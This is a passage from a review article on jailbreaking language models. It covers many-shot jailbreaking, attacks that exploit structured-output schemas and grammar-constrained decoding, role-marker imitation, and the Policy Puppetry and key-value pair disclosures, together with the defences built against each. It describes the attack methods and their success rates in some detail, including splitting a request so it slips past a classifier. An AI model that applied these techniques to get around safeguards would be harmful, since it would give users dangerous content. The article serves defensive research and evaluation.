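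The researchers illustrated this with a tiny two-layer model and text in which users, assistants and tools each drew their words from a different distribution. After instruction tuning, the model relied on the words to identify the speaker. The researchers then trained it to resist messages with misleading words. It learned to resist them but began to rely on imitation markers, which had not fooled it before.

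In a similar experiment on Qwen3.5-27B, a full-sized model, training on one kind of input gave little protection against the other. Training on imitation markers gave no protection against misleading content. Training on misleading content raised the model's accuracy on a few kinds of imitation marker, but to 36.2% at most, and did not improve its accuracy on imitations of Qwen's own template.

This partly supports Ye's view, because the model learned to resist the kind of attack it was trained on without learning to identify roles reliably. But it hadn't just memorised known attacks, since it also resisted new examples of the same kind. This suggests that it had switched to a different cue. So besides perceiving roles or memorising attacks, a model may identify roles from cues that work until someone imitates them.

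### Training models to respect roles

Training on the hierarchy has improved considerably since 2024. Guo and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning while a second model generated new attacks. They chose simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret or including a certain word in every answer, so a short program could check the result without a language model as judge. They also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, so the model couldn't succeed by refusing everything.

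Averaged over 16 tests, the share of responses that respected the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. When human testers adapted their attacks to the model, the share rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The trained model also did better against a separate set of attacks containing fake system messages, though the attacking model might have invented similar ones during training. After training, the model's answers were preferred slightly less often over those of o1, an older OpenAI model (66% of the time, down from 71%).

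Other recent work extends the training data. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models on five levels of authority, while earlier published methods used three or four. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) takes two text-processing instructions and runs a program for each to produce a preferred and a rejected answer without human labelling.

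Structured queries are a simpler approach, with only two levels. In *StruQ* (2024), software separates the developer's prompt from outside data, and training teaches the model to follow only the instructions in the prompt. Reserved delimiters mark the boundary, and a filter removes any copies of them from the data. *StruQ* reports that this stopped a wide range of handwritten injections but only reduced the success of optimised ones.

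*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the delimiters and the filter but changes the training. Each training example contains a real instruction and a stray one in the data, such as a question about dinosaurs in the middle of a programming task. The model learns to prefer answering the real instruction over the stray one. A program can insert the stray instructions, so the method needs no human labels. It reduced the success rate of both handwritten and optimised attacks to nearly zero. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) later broke fine-tuning defences of this type with attacks tailored to the model's architecture, so the near-zero rates apply only to the attacks tested in *SecAlign*.

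### Building the role into the model

A model normally learns about roles only from the tags at the edges of a message. Wallace and colleagues suggested giving each level of authority its own embedding, a list of numbers that the model adds to its representation of every token:

input for a token = token embedding + role embedding

The provider's software would choose the role embedding, so nothing an attacker writes could change it. Several groups have since tried role embeddings, and others have put gaps in the position numbers between messages or given each role a separate stream of text. Edelman and colleagues say that all these designs reportedly increased resistance to prompt injection, but that none of the groups tested them against imitation markers.

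Giving a model a reliable signal of each speaker's role doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. Current templates already provide such a signal, since users can't normally type the real special tokens. A two-layer network could identify every role by finding the latest special token and reading the label after it. Models still rely on weaker cues because those cues work in training. A role embedding makes the right cue much easier to find, but the training data may also need conversations in which the style suggests the wrong role.

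Role probes offer a way to catch the mistake without retraining the model. The software around a model has access to the true role of every message, so it can compare this with the role that a probe finds and raise an alarm when they differ. Ye and colleagues suggested this use without testing it. Edelman and colleagues found that probes of the same kind worked inconsistently as detectors, so they trained new ones on whole artificial conversations made of random tokens. The new probes separated harmless conversations almost perfectly from injections that had fooled the model, and did better than probes trained directly on examples of injections.

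The method needs access to activations, so only the company running the model can apply it. It also misses any injection that succeeds without imitating another role, such as a command the model follows even though its activations correctly mark the command as tool output.

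## Long runs of examples in the prompt

Imitation reasoning and fake user messages can be only a few sentences long. An attacker with more room in the prompt can write dozens or hundreds of exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful requests, then put the real request at the end. The most likely continuation of the text is then an answer to that request too.

### In-context learning

Ordinary users rely on the same tendency. If a prompt lists "France: Paris", "Japan: Tokyo" and "Kenya:", a language model will very probably continue with "Nairobi", although the prompt never mentions capital cities. This is called in-context learning. The model infers a task from examples in its prompt and continues the pattern without any change to its weights. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that performance on a wide variety of tasks improved significantly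 when prompts went from a few examples to hundreds or thousands.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes one mechanism behind this ability, a kind of attention head called an induction head. Suppose a text reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". At the second "cat", an induction head finds the word that followed the first one ("sat") and makes it more likely to come next. Once the model has written "sat", the head makes "on" more likely in the same way, and the model can repeat the whole sentence. The rule doesn't depend on what the words mean, so it can work on sequences that never occurred in training. The paper argues that induction heads also play a major role in forms of in-context learning that go beyond literal copying.

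*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a causal test in which researchers switched off the induction heads while models predicted artificial sequences of tokens. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then did no better than chance, while a model with 3 billion did much worse than before but still beat chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. But artificial sequences are an easy case for a copying mechanism, and answering a new harmful question takes more than copying.

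### Many-shot jailbreaking

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) measured how compliance changes as the number of harmful examples grows. Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. They tested harmful requests, yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy, and harmless questions preceded by examples of insulting answers. The table gives the ASR for harmful requests, scored by a classifier that detects refusals.

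| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Regulated content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 6% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 64 | 14% | 37% | 33% | 31% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

The ASR was still rising in every category at the longest prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens. The classifier looked only for refusals, so some of the answers counted as successes may have been useless. Part of the team, working with separate code, ran a stricter test with 200 requests from HarmBench and had GPT-4 judge whether the answers were harmful. With 128 examples, the ASR was 31%, compared with 2% for the best attack HarmBench had already tried on Claude 2.0.

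The evidence for other models is narrower. Anil and colleagues compared Claude 2.0 with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B on the personality questions, where about 128 examples were enough to make every model adopt the harmful behaviour. But these questions only required a "yes" or "no", which is very different from writing out dangerous instructions.

The range of topics in the examples also mattered. When the final request concerned deception, examples about discrimination alone didn't work on Claude 2.0, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as the standard mixture. The examples therefore had to be varied but didn't have to cover the topic of the request, perhaps because varied examples suggest a general habit of answering harmful requests.

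Changing the speaker labels did not stop the attack either, and seemed to make it slightly more effective. The researchers swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". When harmless conversations used unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange" as labels, the model's activations at these words came to resemble those at the usual labels over the first few exchanges. The model can therefore learn who is speaking from the conversation itself.

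### The power law

To describe the trend, Anil and colleagues measured how likely the model was to give a particular harmful answer after n examples, and fitted a power law:

average of −log P(harmful answer | n examples) = C × n^(−α) + K

The left side is zero if the model is certain to give that answer and grows as the answer becomes less likely. On the right, C is the size, at one example, of the part that shrinks as examples are added. The exponent α determines how quickly it shrinks. K is a floor that does not depend on the number of examples.

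Suppose α is 0.5, C is 8 and K is 1. Going from 4 to 64 examples multiplies n by 16, which divides the shrinking part by 16^0.5, or 4, from 4 to 1. The total falls from 5 to 2. With natural logarithms, the probability of the answer rises from about 0.7% to about 14%. Dividing the shrinking part by 4 again would take 1,024 examples.

If K is zero, the law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. C sets the line's height (its intercept), and α sets its slope.

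The law does not directly predict the attack success rate, because it tracks the probability of one exact answer when many others would be just as harmful. Any particular long answer is improbable. With 64 examples, the measure was still in the hundreds for Claude 2.0's answers to harmful requests, although the model already complied with up to 37% of them. The measure is useful because it can show that an attack is getting closer to working before any attempt succeeds.

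### The same law on harmless tasks

The base model behind Claude 2.0 followed the same kind of law on six sets of questions unrelated to safety, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and logic. This is the main evidence about why models comply, because it suggests that the attack uses the same ability that makes examples useful in ordinary prompts. Anil and colleagues warn that it may be hard to prevent the attack without damaging that ability. In terms of competing objectives, the examples strengthen the model's tendency to continue the pattern until it outweighs the training to refuse.

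However, two curves of the same shape don't prove a shared mechanism. The researchers showed mathematically that a very simple mechanism could produce such a curve. In their toy model, each example yields a list of numbers, one attention head averages these lists, and the rest of the network turns the average into an answer. The average of n examples typically differs from its long-run value by an amount proportional to 1/√n. Deviations in opposite directions cancel out in the expected success rate, which leaves an effect proportional to the square of that amount, or 1/n, a power law with an exponent of 1. But the exponents fitted to real models varied, and the researchers left the question of whether real models use this mechanism to later work.

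Model size also seems to matter. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to need fewer examples and had larger exponents. On two harmless benchmarks, though, a formula in which size changes the floor but not the exponent accurately fit an older family of models. Larger models may therefore learn faster from examples on some tasks and only start from a better position on others.

### What fine-tuning does to the intercept and the slope

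Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning made harmful answers less likely when the prompt contained no examples. They raised the power law's intercept but did not reduce its exponent, so each additional example was still about as effective as before.

Anil and colleagues also trained models to give harmless answers to prompts containing up to ten harmful examples, then tested them with up to 30. Again, the intercept rose and the slope changed little.

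If only C changes, an attacker can compensate with a longer prompt. The number of examples has to grow by this factor:

(new C / old C)^(1/α)

With α at 0.5, doubling C forces the attacker to use four times as many examples. That could be enough protection for a model that accepts only short inputs, but input limits grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million during 2023. An attacker can also add the kind of dictated opening that Wei and colleagues had studied, which made the attack more successful at every length. Reducing α to zero would stop additional examples from helping.

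Changes to the prompt worked less consistently. With 205 examples, the attack succeeded on 61% of requests to Claude 2.0. Putting 20 examples of refusals before them reduced the success rate to 54%. Putting one written warning before the examples and another after the final request reduced it to 2%. The researchers did not measure how the warnings affect harmless requests. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), which announced the research, reports that the company had briefed other developers in advance and added mitigations to its own systems.

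### Training that flattened the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) reported a more encouraging result with Llama 3.1 8B in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that ended in an appropriate answer. Half of the attacks used the model's real role markers and half used imitations, because attackers have to invent their own markers when a provider strips the real ones from user input.

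With 48 examples in the prompt, two language models judged about 55% of the original model's answers to one set of harmful requests appropriate, compared with 98% of the fine-tuned model's. When the examples showed an assistant insulting the user, fine-tuning raised the share from about 4% to 98%. On three of the four test sets, fine-tuning flattened or slightly reversed the trend towards more harmful answers as examples were added. On the fourth, the trend continued but was weaker.

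Ackerman and Panickssery think the imitation markers made the difference, since models trained without them did not generalise. Another possible reason is the length of the training attacks, which contained up to 49 examples of harmful answers or 65 of insults. The tests stopped at 48 examples, within the trained range, while Anil's group tested three times the trained length. The two studies also used very different models. Testing the fine-tuned Llama with several hundred examples would help show whether training removed the effect of additional examples at all lengths or only at those in the training data.

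On the test set where the slope remained, the researchers projected that attacks would begin to work again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They gave the model's context limit as 8,192 tokens, about a quarter of that length. But a later study gave the same model 128 examples of up to 2,000 characters each, which probably takes far more than 8,192 tokens, so the model may be able to read a prompt long enough for the attacks to work.

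Stripping role markers also worked well without fine-tuning. The original model then responded appropriately to at least 99% of harmful requests, although it still insulted users more than half the time. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that this small model had trouble reading the imitation markers. If so, stripping would protect a more capable model less, and changing the labels did not protect Claude 2.0.

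The fine-tuned model learned a new pattern from strings of digits as well as the original did. This is some evidence that a model can resist harmful examples without damage to its in-context learning in general, though it comes from one artificial task. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests than the original, but the judges usually preferred the original's answers in long harmless conversations.

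### Examples as evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a theory of how examples override a model's usual behaviour. They treat the model as if it had a degree of belief in each of two possibilities, such as a neutral persona and a psychopathic one, and updated this belief with every example:

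log-odds after n examples = starting log-odds + evidence from the examples

The evidence grows more slowly than n, the number of examples, so each new example adds less than the one before. Suppose the starting log-odds are −4, a probability of about 2%, and the evidence equals the square root of n. The probability is then 12% after 4 examples, 50% after 16 and 98% after 64. Behaviour therefore changes slowly at first, then quickly around a turning point, and then levels off.

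This gives a simple interpretation of the fine-tuning results from Anil's group. If safety training lowers the starting log-odds from −4 to −8 but leaves the evidence from each example unchanged, the turning point moves from 16 examples to 64. The model is safer with short prompts, but a long enough prompt still changes its behaviour.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the theory mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, using yes/no questions about five personas. They also steered the model's activations, which the theory treats as changing the starting log-odds. At steering strengths left out of the fitting, predicted and measured probabilities correlated at 0.98. The theory therefore predicts the turning point well in this setting, but other formulas with a similar S shape might fit about as well. The questions also had one-word answers, while a model writing instructions has many more than two options.

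### Tests on newer models

Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, mixed examples of an assistant answering harmful requests with examples of it answering harmless ones, then tested four open-weight models on 1,404 harmful requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, compliance generally rose with the proportion of harmful examples, so these models learned more than that the assistant always complies. Compliance stayed low in gpt-oss-20b, even with 128 examples.

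Dai and Patel suggest that OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b against many-shot attacks. Any protection this gave was narrow, because the same model was highly vulnerable to imitations of its own reasoning.

Adding harmless examples while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed made Llama and Gemma comply less with the final harmful request. The harmful examples stayed next to that request, so greater distance from it doesn't explain the drop. Harmless examples had no clear effect on OLMo and slightly increased compliance in gpt-oss-20b. They also increased compliance in an earlier version of OLMo that had only had supervised fine-tuning. This effect disappeared after the next stage, which trains a model to prefer some answers over others. At least in the OLMo family, preference training seems to separate general helpfulness from compliance with harmful requests.

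The order of the examples also mattered. With 32 of each kind, compliance was highest when the harmful ones came last. Depending on the model, it was 13 to 35 percentage points higher than when they came first, except in gpt-oss-20b, which resisted whatever the order. This may help explain why refusals at the start of the prompt protected Claude 2.0 much less than warnings that included one at the end. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) recommends safety mechanisms that take position into account.

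The basic effect has therefore recurred in some newer open-weight models. The power law has weaker support in newer models. Ackerman and Panickssery reproduced it on Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, but Dai and Patel did not fit a power law to their newer models. Neither study repeated the comparison of model sizes or the test of written warnings, and neither attacked a closed model.

Results in other papers vary widely. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) reports an attack success rate of 12.5% for many-shot jailbreaking on a Mistral model, compared with 41.3% for an attack that repeatedly revises the request. But it describes the many-shot method as highly effective on Gemini Flash. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) claims that completing a pattern from only a few examples can bypass safety training in GPT-5.4.

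Dai and Patel also checked whether a model that copies the examples' format also copies their compliance. They started every example answer with the same words, either a neutral "Answer:" or an eager offer of help. Llama copied the neutral opening in 87% of its refusals and the eager one in 52%, so it often offered to help and then refused. Gemma used the eager opening in 52% of its compliant answers but in almost none of its refusals. Its refusals almost never used the neutral opening either, which makes it less likely that the eager words themselves caused the compliance. In Llama, following a format and complying with a request are partly separate, and an answer that starts with the copied opening can still refuse if the rest of the answer has room for a refusal.

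## Required output formats that leave no room to refuse

A developer can specify what every part of a model's answer must contain, which leaves no room for a refusal. Software often needs answers in a fixed format. For example, a program that turns emails into calendar entries needs a name, a date and a list of guests, and would fail if it received a paragraph about the event instead. The developer supplies a schema, a formal description of the structure the answer must have. Most schemas describe JSON, and providers call the feature structured output.

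### How a decoder enforces a schema

A model usually follows a schema when the prompt asks it to, but not always. To guarantee a valid answer, a provider can use constrained decoding. The decoder is the software that picks each token according to the model's probabilities. Before each pick, it works out which tokens could still lead to an answer that fits the schema. It blocks all the others and rescales the probabilities that remain:

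p′(t) = p(t) / Z, if the schema allows token t

p′(t) = 0, if it does not

Here p(t) is the model's original probability for the token, and Z is the total probability of all the allowed tokens.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.95 to tokens that begin a refusal, 0.04 to tokens that begin a harmful answer and 0.01 to tokens that begin a harmless one. If the schema rules out the refusal, Z is 0.05, and dividing by it raises the harmful opening to 0.8 and the harmless one to 0.2. A model that would have refused 95% of the time now starts a harmful answer 80% of the time, although its weights and the prompt are the same.

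The rescaling keeps the ratio between allowed tokens at 4 to 1. More refusal training might raise the probability of refusing from 0.95 to 0.99, but if the remaining 0.01 still splits 4 to 1, the constrained model is as harmful as before. To be safe under a constraint, a model has to give harmless answers a higher probability than harmful ones among those the schema allows.

A model can write a refusal in a schema that has a free-text field, but not in one that accepts only a number or a value from a fixed list.

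### Why the opening of an answer matters so much

A schema can also dictate the first words of an answer, which strongly influence the rest. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of Llama 2, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot".

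To measure how deep safety training reaches, they collected harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. They gave each answer to a chat model and its base version one token at a time, and compared the two models' predictions for the next token:

difference at token k = KL(chat model's prediction ‖ base model's prediction)

The KL divergence is zero when two predictions are identical and grows as they become more different. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer has started, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

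This measure isn't conclusive by itself, because any two models will tend to agree on the later words of an answer, which are often easy to predict. But a behavioural test supports it. Llama 2 7B Chat continued with harmful content 42% of the time when the researchers supplied the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, and 57% of the time when they supplied the first 40.

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to how developers train models. People who write example answers don't start helping with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's own answers, and if nearly all of them open with a refusal, the developer has few harmful openings to penalise.

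As a remedy, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. Half the time, the refusal came after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, so the model learned to break off and refuse. The training also included ordinary requests with the model's original answers, to preserve its usefulness.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
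| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The supplied openings were no longer than those used in training, so the large drops in the first two rows are not surprising. The training didn't include suffixes or unusual sampling settings, so the improvement there is better evidence that shallow training contributes to several weaknesses. Retraining made the model's answers only slightly worse. Judges preferred the original model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 51.8% of the time, and the retrained model's 49.5% of the time.

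A second experiment also suggests that the first tokens matter. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its attack success rate (ASR) from 1.5% to 88.9%. Fine-tuning on the same examples with a strong penalty for changes to the first five tokens raised it only to 4.6%.

Later work has extended the effect further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, its staged training averaged 9.0 on this measure, compared with 3.3 for a standard method. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models carry a signal of harm that grows clearer deeper into a harmful answer. Partway through the answer, the researchers inserted the template tokens that introduce the assistant's turn, and the signal was easiest to read at those tokens.

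However, a model trained to recover breaks off and writes a sentence refusing the request. A strict schema blocks that sentence at token 50 as well as at token 1, so this training protects better against supplied openings than against required formats.

### Harmful content in the schema

A schema can carry content as well as structure, so an attacker can put all or part of a harmful request in the schema while the prompt looks harmless. *Output Constraints as Attack Surface* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used this method and, in its first version from March 2025, reported an average attack success rate of 96.2% with one query per request, on models that included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A later version, for a 2026 security conference, covers 13 models.

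The table shows results on AdvBench with no filters. The "schema only" attack puts the harmful content in the schema, and the "split" attack divides it between the schema and the prompt.

| Model | Plain request | Schema only | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.2% | 100% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.1% | 99.0% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5% | 95.8% | 98.5% |

Newer and larger models were no better at resisting the split attack. Its average success rate over five benchmarks, as judged by GPT-4o, ranged from 94.3% to 99.5% across GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attack also scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that rewards convincing and specific answers.

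Filters that check only the prompt missed the schema-only attack. On Llama 3.1 8B, a filter called JBShield cut the success rates of five prompt-based jailbreaks to less than 1%. When Zhang and colleagues moved the harmful content into the schema, the success rates were identical with and without the filter. For one of the five jailbreaks, the filter cut the ordinary version's success rate from 65.9% to 0%, while the schema version's stayed at 74.1%. This was almost inevitable, since JBShield never examines the schema. It matters because, according to the group's summary, *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2026), the schema could come from a malicious tool that an agent uses while the user's own prompt is innocent.

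### Ordinary programming grammars

A schema can weaken refusal even if it contains nothing harmful. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) sent models 502 plain requests for malicious code and required the answers to be valid Python. They used a standard grammar of the kind developers use to avoid syntax errors. The table gives averages over two benchmarks, first for answers that a language model judged harmful, then for code that it judged to fulfill the request.

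| Models | Harmful, no constraint | Harmful, Python only | Works as asked, no constraint | Works as asked, Python only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five run locally | 54.9% | 81.8% | 36.6% | 54.6% |
| Five hosted by a provider | 22.0% | 67.4% | 11.0% | 36.6% |

The effect varied widely between models. On one benchmark, the constraint raised the ASR of MiniMax-M2.7 from 20% to 86% and that of GPT-5 from 32% to 55%. Llama 3 8B, which already complied with most of the requests without the constraint, rose only from 60% to 63%. Much of the code judged harmful, especially from the hosted models, did not do what the attacker wanted. On a sample of 100 answers, the judge agreed with human labels 87% of the time about harm and 85% about function, so the rates could be off by several points, but not by enough to explain the rise for the hosted models.

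Zhang, Lu and Li attribute the result to safety training that teaches refusal only in natural language. To check this, they trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to prefer written refusals over harmful code. The training worked well when the models didn't have to write Python, but much less well when they did. Under that requirement, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B still gave harmful answers to 77% of requests, down from 83% before the training. The rates for the other two models fell more, from 84% to 46% and from 67% to 47%, so training on refusals carries over to code to some extent.

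Their remedy, CodeShield, also teaches the model what to do when it can't refuse in words. For each of 2,000 harmful requests, the training ranks a written refusal above harmless code, and harmless code above harmful code. The harmless code is picked at random from a coding dataset and is unrelated to the request. In terms of the earlier example, this changes the ratio between the allowed answers as well as raising the probability of refusing. With the Python constraint, ASR fell to 5–8% in all three models.

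The snippets are random because an attacker could adjust the grammar to exclude a harmless answer that was always the same. The researchers had another language model revise the grammar for up to ten rounds to get around CodeShield, and the attack success rate never exceeded 13%.

However, CodeShield can make a model worse at ordinary programming. Llama 3 8B solved 47% of standard programming problems on the first try after the training, down from 54%, although the two Qwen models changed by only about 2 points. A model that misclassifies a harmless request as malicious might also return unrelated code without explanation, which could confuse a developer more than a refusal would. The tests probably don't show how often this happens, because their problems don't resemble requests for malware.

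### Forced to comply or inclined to

A required format can prevent a refusal in two ways. The decoder may block the tokens that a refusal needs, which forces the model to output something else. Or the model may be able to refuse but be more likely to follow the format.

Wei and colleagues asked for JSON only in their prompts and did not use a decoder that blocked refusals. GPT-4 could still have refused, but it complied much more often, which is evidence that the requested format made it more inclined to comply.

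Zhang and colleagues looked for both effects in the token probabilities of Phi-3.5-MoE. The model's probability of refusing a plain request was close to 100%, and the JSON format roughly halved it. Refusals were evidently still possible, so part of the drop probably came from the model being less inclined to refuse. With the schema-only attack, direct refusals disappeared, but harmless tokens stayed highly probable. Harmful tokens became the most likely only when the researchers also added a system prompt. For this model, blocking the refusal wasn't enough to produce a harmful answer. This case study covered one model and short sequences, so other models may behave differently.

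The Python experiment is the best evidence that blocking matters, because only the decoder changes while the model and the request stay the same. But the constraint still leaves some safe answers. Python normally allows comments, where a model could write a refusal, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini often responded with a statement that does nothing. When Zhang, Lu and Li blocked that statement as well, GPT-5's ASR on one benchmark rose from 55% to 70%. So even when the decoder forced GPT-5 to write code, the model still had some tendency to keep the code harmless.

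The split attack seems to depend less on blocking refusals than the schema-only attack does. The model has to put the request together from its parts, and Llama 3 8B was bad at this. On 50 requests, the split attack succeeded 24% of the time and the schema-only attack 84%. Attacks with Base64 prompts also depend on the model's capability, which suggests that the split attack works through mismatched generalisation too. Researchers could test this by sending the same parts without enforcing the schema.

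### Keeping a way to refuse

The most direct defence against blocking is to reserve a refusal token that no schema can remove. In the worked example, if this token had a probability of 0.95, it would keep at least that probability after rescaling. The model would have to learn to use the token, because the probability it gives to "I cannot" doesn't move there automatically. Zhang and colleagues suggested such tokens but did not test them.

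OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* describes a separate refusal value that lets a program detect when the model has declined to give the requested output. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, warns that a response may not match the schema if the model refuses for safety reasons, so developers' software has to handle both outcomes. Anthropic's documentation describes refusals as successful responses with a special stop reason and a field that identifies the policy category.

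Zhang's group attacked a version of GPT-4o that was among the first to support OpenAI's feature, which gives the model a documented way to refuse, and it still complied almost every time. To refuse, the model has to recognise the request as harmful, and hiding the request in a schema may prevent that. On an open-weight model, the user also controls the decoder and can block a token reserved for refusal like any other, so protection has to come from training, as it does for chat templates.

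CodeShield is one example of such training. Zhang's group tested a version of Llama 3 8B with another kind, which redirects harmful internal states while the model writes. This training reduced the ASR of the schema-only attack from 84% to 32%, with almost no effect on how often the model produced valid JSON for harmless schemas. When the researchers combined the schema with a prompt-based jailbreak, the ASR was 78%.

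### Screening schemas and finished answers

A provider can also screen the schema for harmful content. When Zhang and colleagues gave the schemas to Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, it flagged 97.7% of the schema-only attacks on AdvBench but only 1.7% of the split attacks. Checking the prompt and schema together raised detection of the split attack to 28.6% for Llama Guard and 24.2% for GPT-4o. The paper's headline figure, that 75.8% of split attacks evade a joint check, is based on GPT-4o. With Llama Guard it would be about 71%.

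The researchers calculated most of the split attack's success rates with screening instead of measuring them. They multiplied the success rate without screening by the share of attacks that the classifier missed, which assumes that the classifier catches successful and unsuccessful attacks equally often. They also applied the detection rate from AdvBench to the other benchmarks.

Detection fell to 5.3% for GPT-4o when the two parts of the attack arrived in different turns of a conversation, because the classifier checked one request at a time. Checking the whole conversation could help, but the researchers consider it too slow and expensive. A classifier more capable than GPT-4o might also connect the parts better.

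Schema screening would not stop the Python constraint, because a standard grammar contains nothing suspicious. An ordinary prompt filter should catch many of the requests in that experiment because they were openly harmful, but Zhang, Lu and Li assumed that the defender had no such filter. A provider that offers structured output therefore needs to check both the prompt and the schema.

A filter that checks the finished answer can work regardless of where the harmful content came from. Zhang and colleagues object that this check adds delay and cost, and that some harmful answers look just like legitimate material for testing safety filters. They say providers often leave it out for these reasons. Their success rates count only attacks that got past prompt and schema checks, so they don't show how many harmful answers an output filter would stop. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes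 filters that clear the content of any response they block. It also describes filters that stop the model partway through. Google's *Structured outputs* describes a separate feature for producing responses that follow a developer's JSON schema.

Zhang's group reported the weakness to OpenAI and Google in early 2025. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* notes that outsiders can't see what either company changed, and warns against assuming that any service is now safe. The researchers did not test Claude, because its public interface had no comparable feature. Anthropic introduced one in November 2025, according to *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025), and made it generally available in February 2026. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* now lists the feature for models up to Claude Opus 5.5 and confirms that it uses constrained decoding. Zhang, Lu and Li didn't test Claude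 either, so neither study measures how reliably Claude refuses harmful requests when its output must follow a schema.

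## Policy files and verse: disclosures about deployed products

A JSON schema is a real setting, which the provider's software enforces. An attacker can also type text that only looks like a setting into an ordinary message, hoping the model will obey it. HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI systems, publicised such an attack in April 2025 under the name Policy Puppetry. In *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs*, McCauley, Yeung and colleagues (2025) describe prompts laid out like the policy or configuration files that tell software what it may do. They say that a single template got harmful content from models by eight developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their post also advertises HiddenLayer's monitoring platform as a remedy, so the company had a commercial interest in the weakness looking serious and hard to fix.

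### Two demonstrations of Policy Puppetry

McCauley and colleagues built a healthcare chatbot whose system prompt told it to answer every request for medical advice with a fixed apology. A user prompt written in the style of a policy file still got it to produce a treatment plan. Training on the instruction hierarchy is meant to prevent a user's text from overriding the developer's, as it did here. But the request was harmless, so the demonstration provides little evidence about refusal training. The user prompt also banned common refusal phrases, a tactic that had some success by itself when Wei and colleagues tried it on GPT-4.

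In their more famous claim, about harmful requests, McCauley and colleagues mark all 21 models they list as vulnerable, 18 with the standard template and three (OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) after minor adjustments. They don't report how many requests they sent, how many attempts each one took, who judged the answers or how the models responded to the same requests in plain words. A "yes" in their list could therefore mean that a model complied once in twenty tries or every time.

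Besides the policy layout, the template also uses role-play, altered spelling of the harmful words, a ban on refusal phrases and rules about the form of the answer. Any of these could weaken refusal without the layout. Role-play supplies a fictional excuse, altered spelling may get past a keyword filter, and a ban on refusal phrases sets up competing objectives.

The exact file syntax seems to matter little. According to McCauley and colleagues, the prompts don't have to be strict XML (a common markup language for such files), they work in several formats, and a version of about 200 tokens does nearly as well. When the three reasoning models resisted, the researchers kept the layout and elaborated the part containing the harmful request, adding more disguised spelling and more story. This suggests that role-play and spelling accounted for much of the effect, at least on those models. However,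 text without XML tags can still read like a set of official rules, and a model might respond to that.

To separate these influences, researchers would need to ablate each ingredient and make many attempts per request. They could also use role probes to test whether a model mistakes rules for the developer's text more often when the rules are in a policy file than when they are in casual prose. HiddenLayer says the attack exploits the way developers train models on instructions and policies. This explanation is plausible, but none of the demonstrations tests it.

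### Requests written as key-value pairs

Six weeks before HiddenLayer's post, the researcher Mike Takahashi disclosed a simpler attack to 0DIN, a programme that Mozilla founded to reward people who find weaknesses in AI models. *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Key-Value Pairs" Tactic*, which 0DIN published in October 2025, describes a request written as a list of settings, each with a name and a value. 0DIN says models interpret such a list as configuration parameters instead of natural language.

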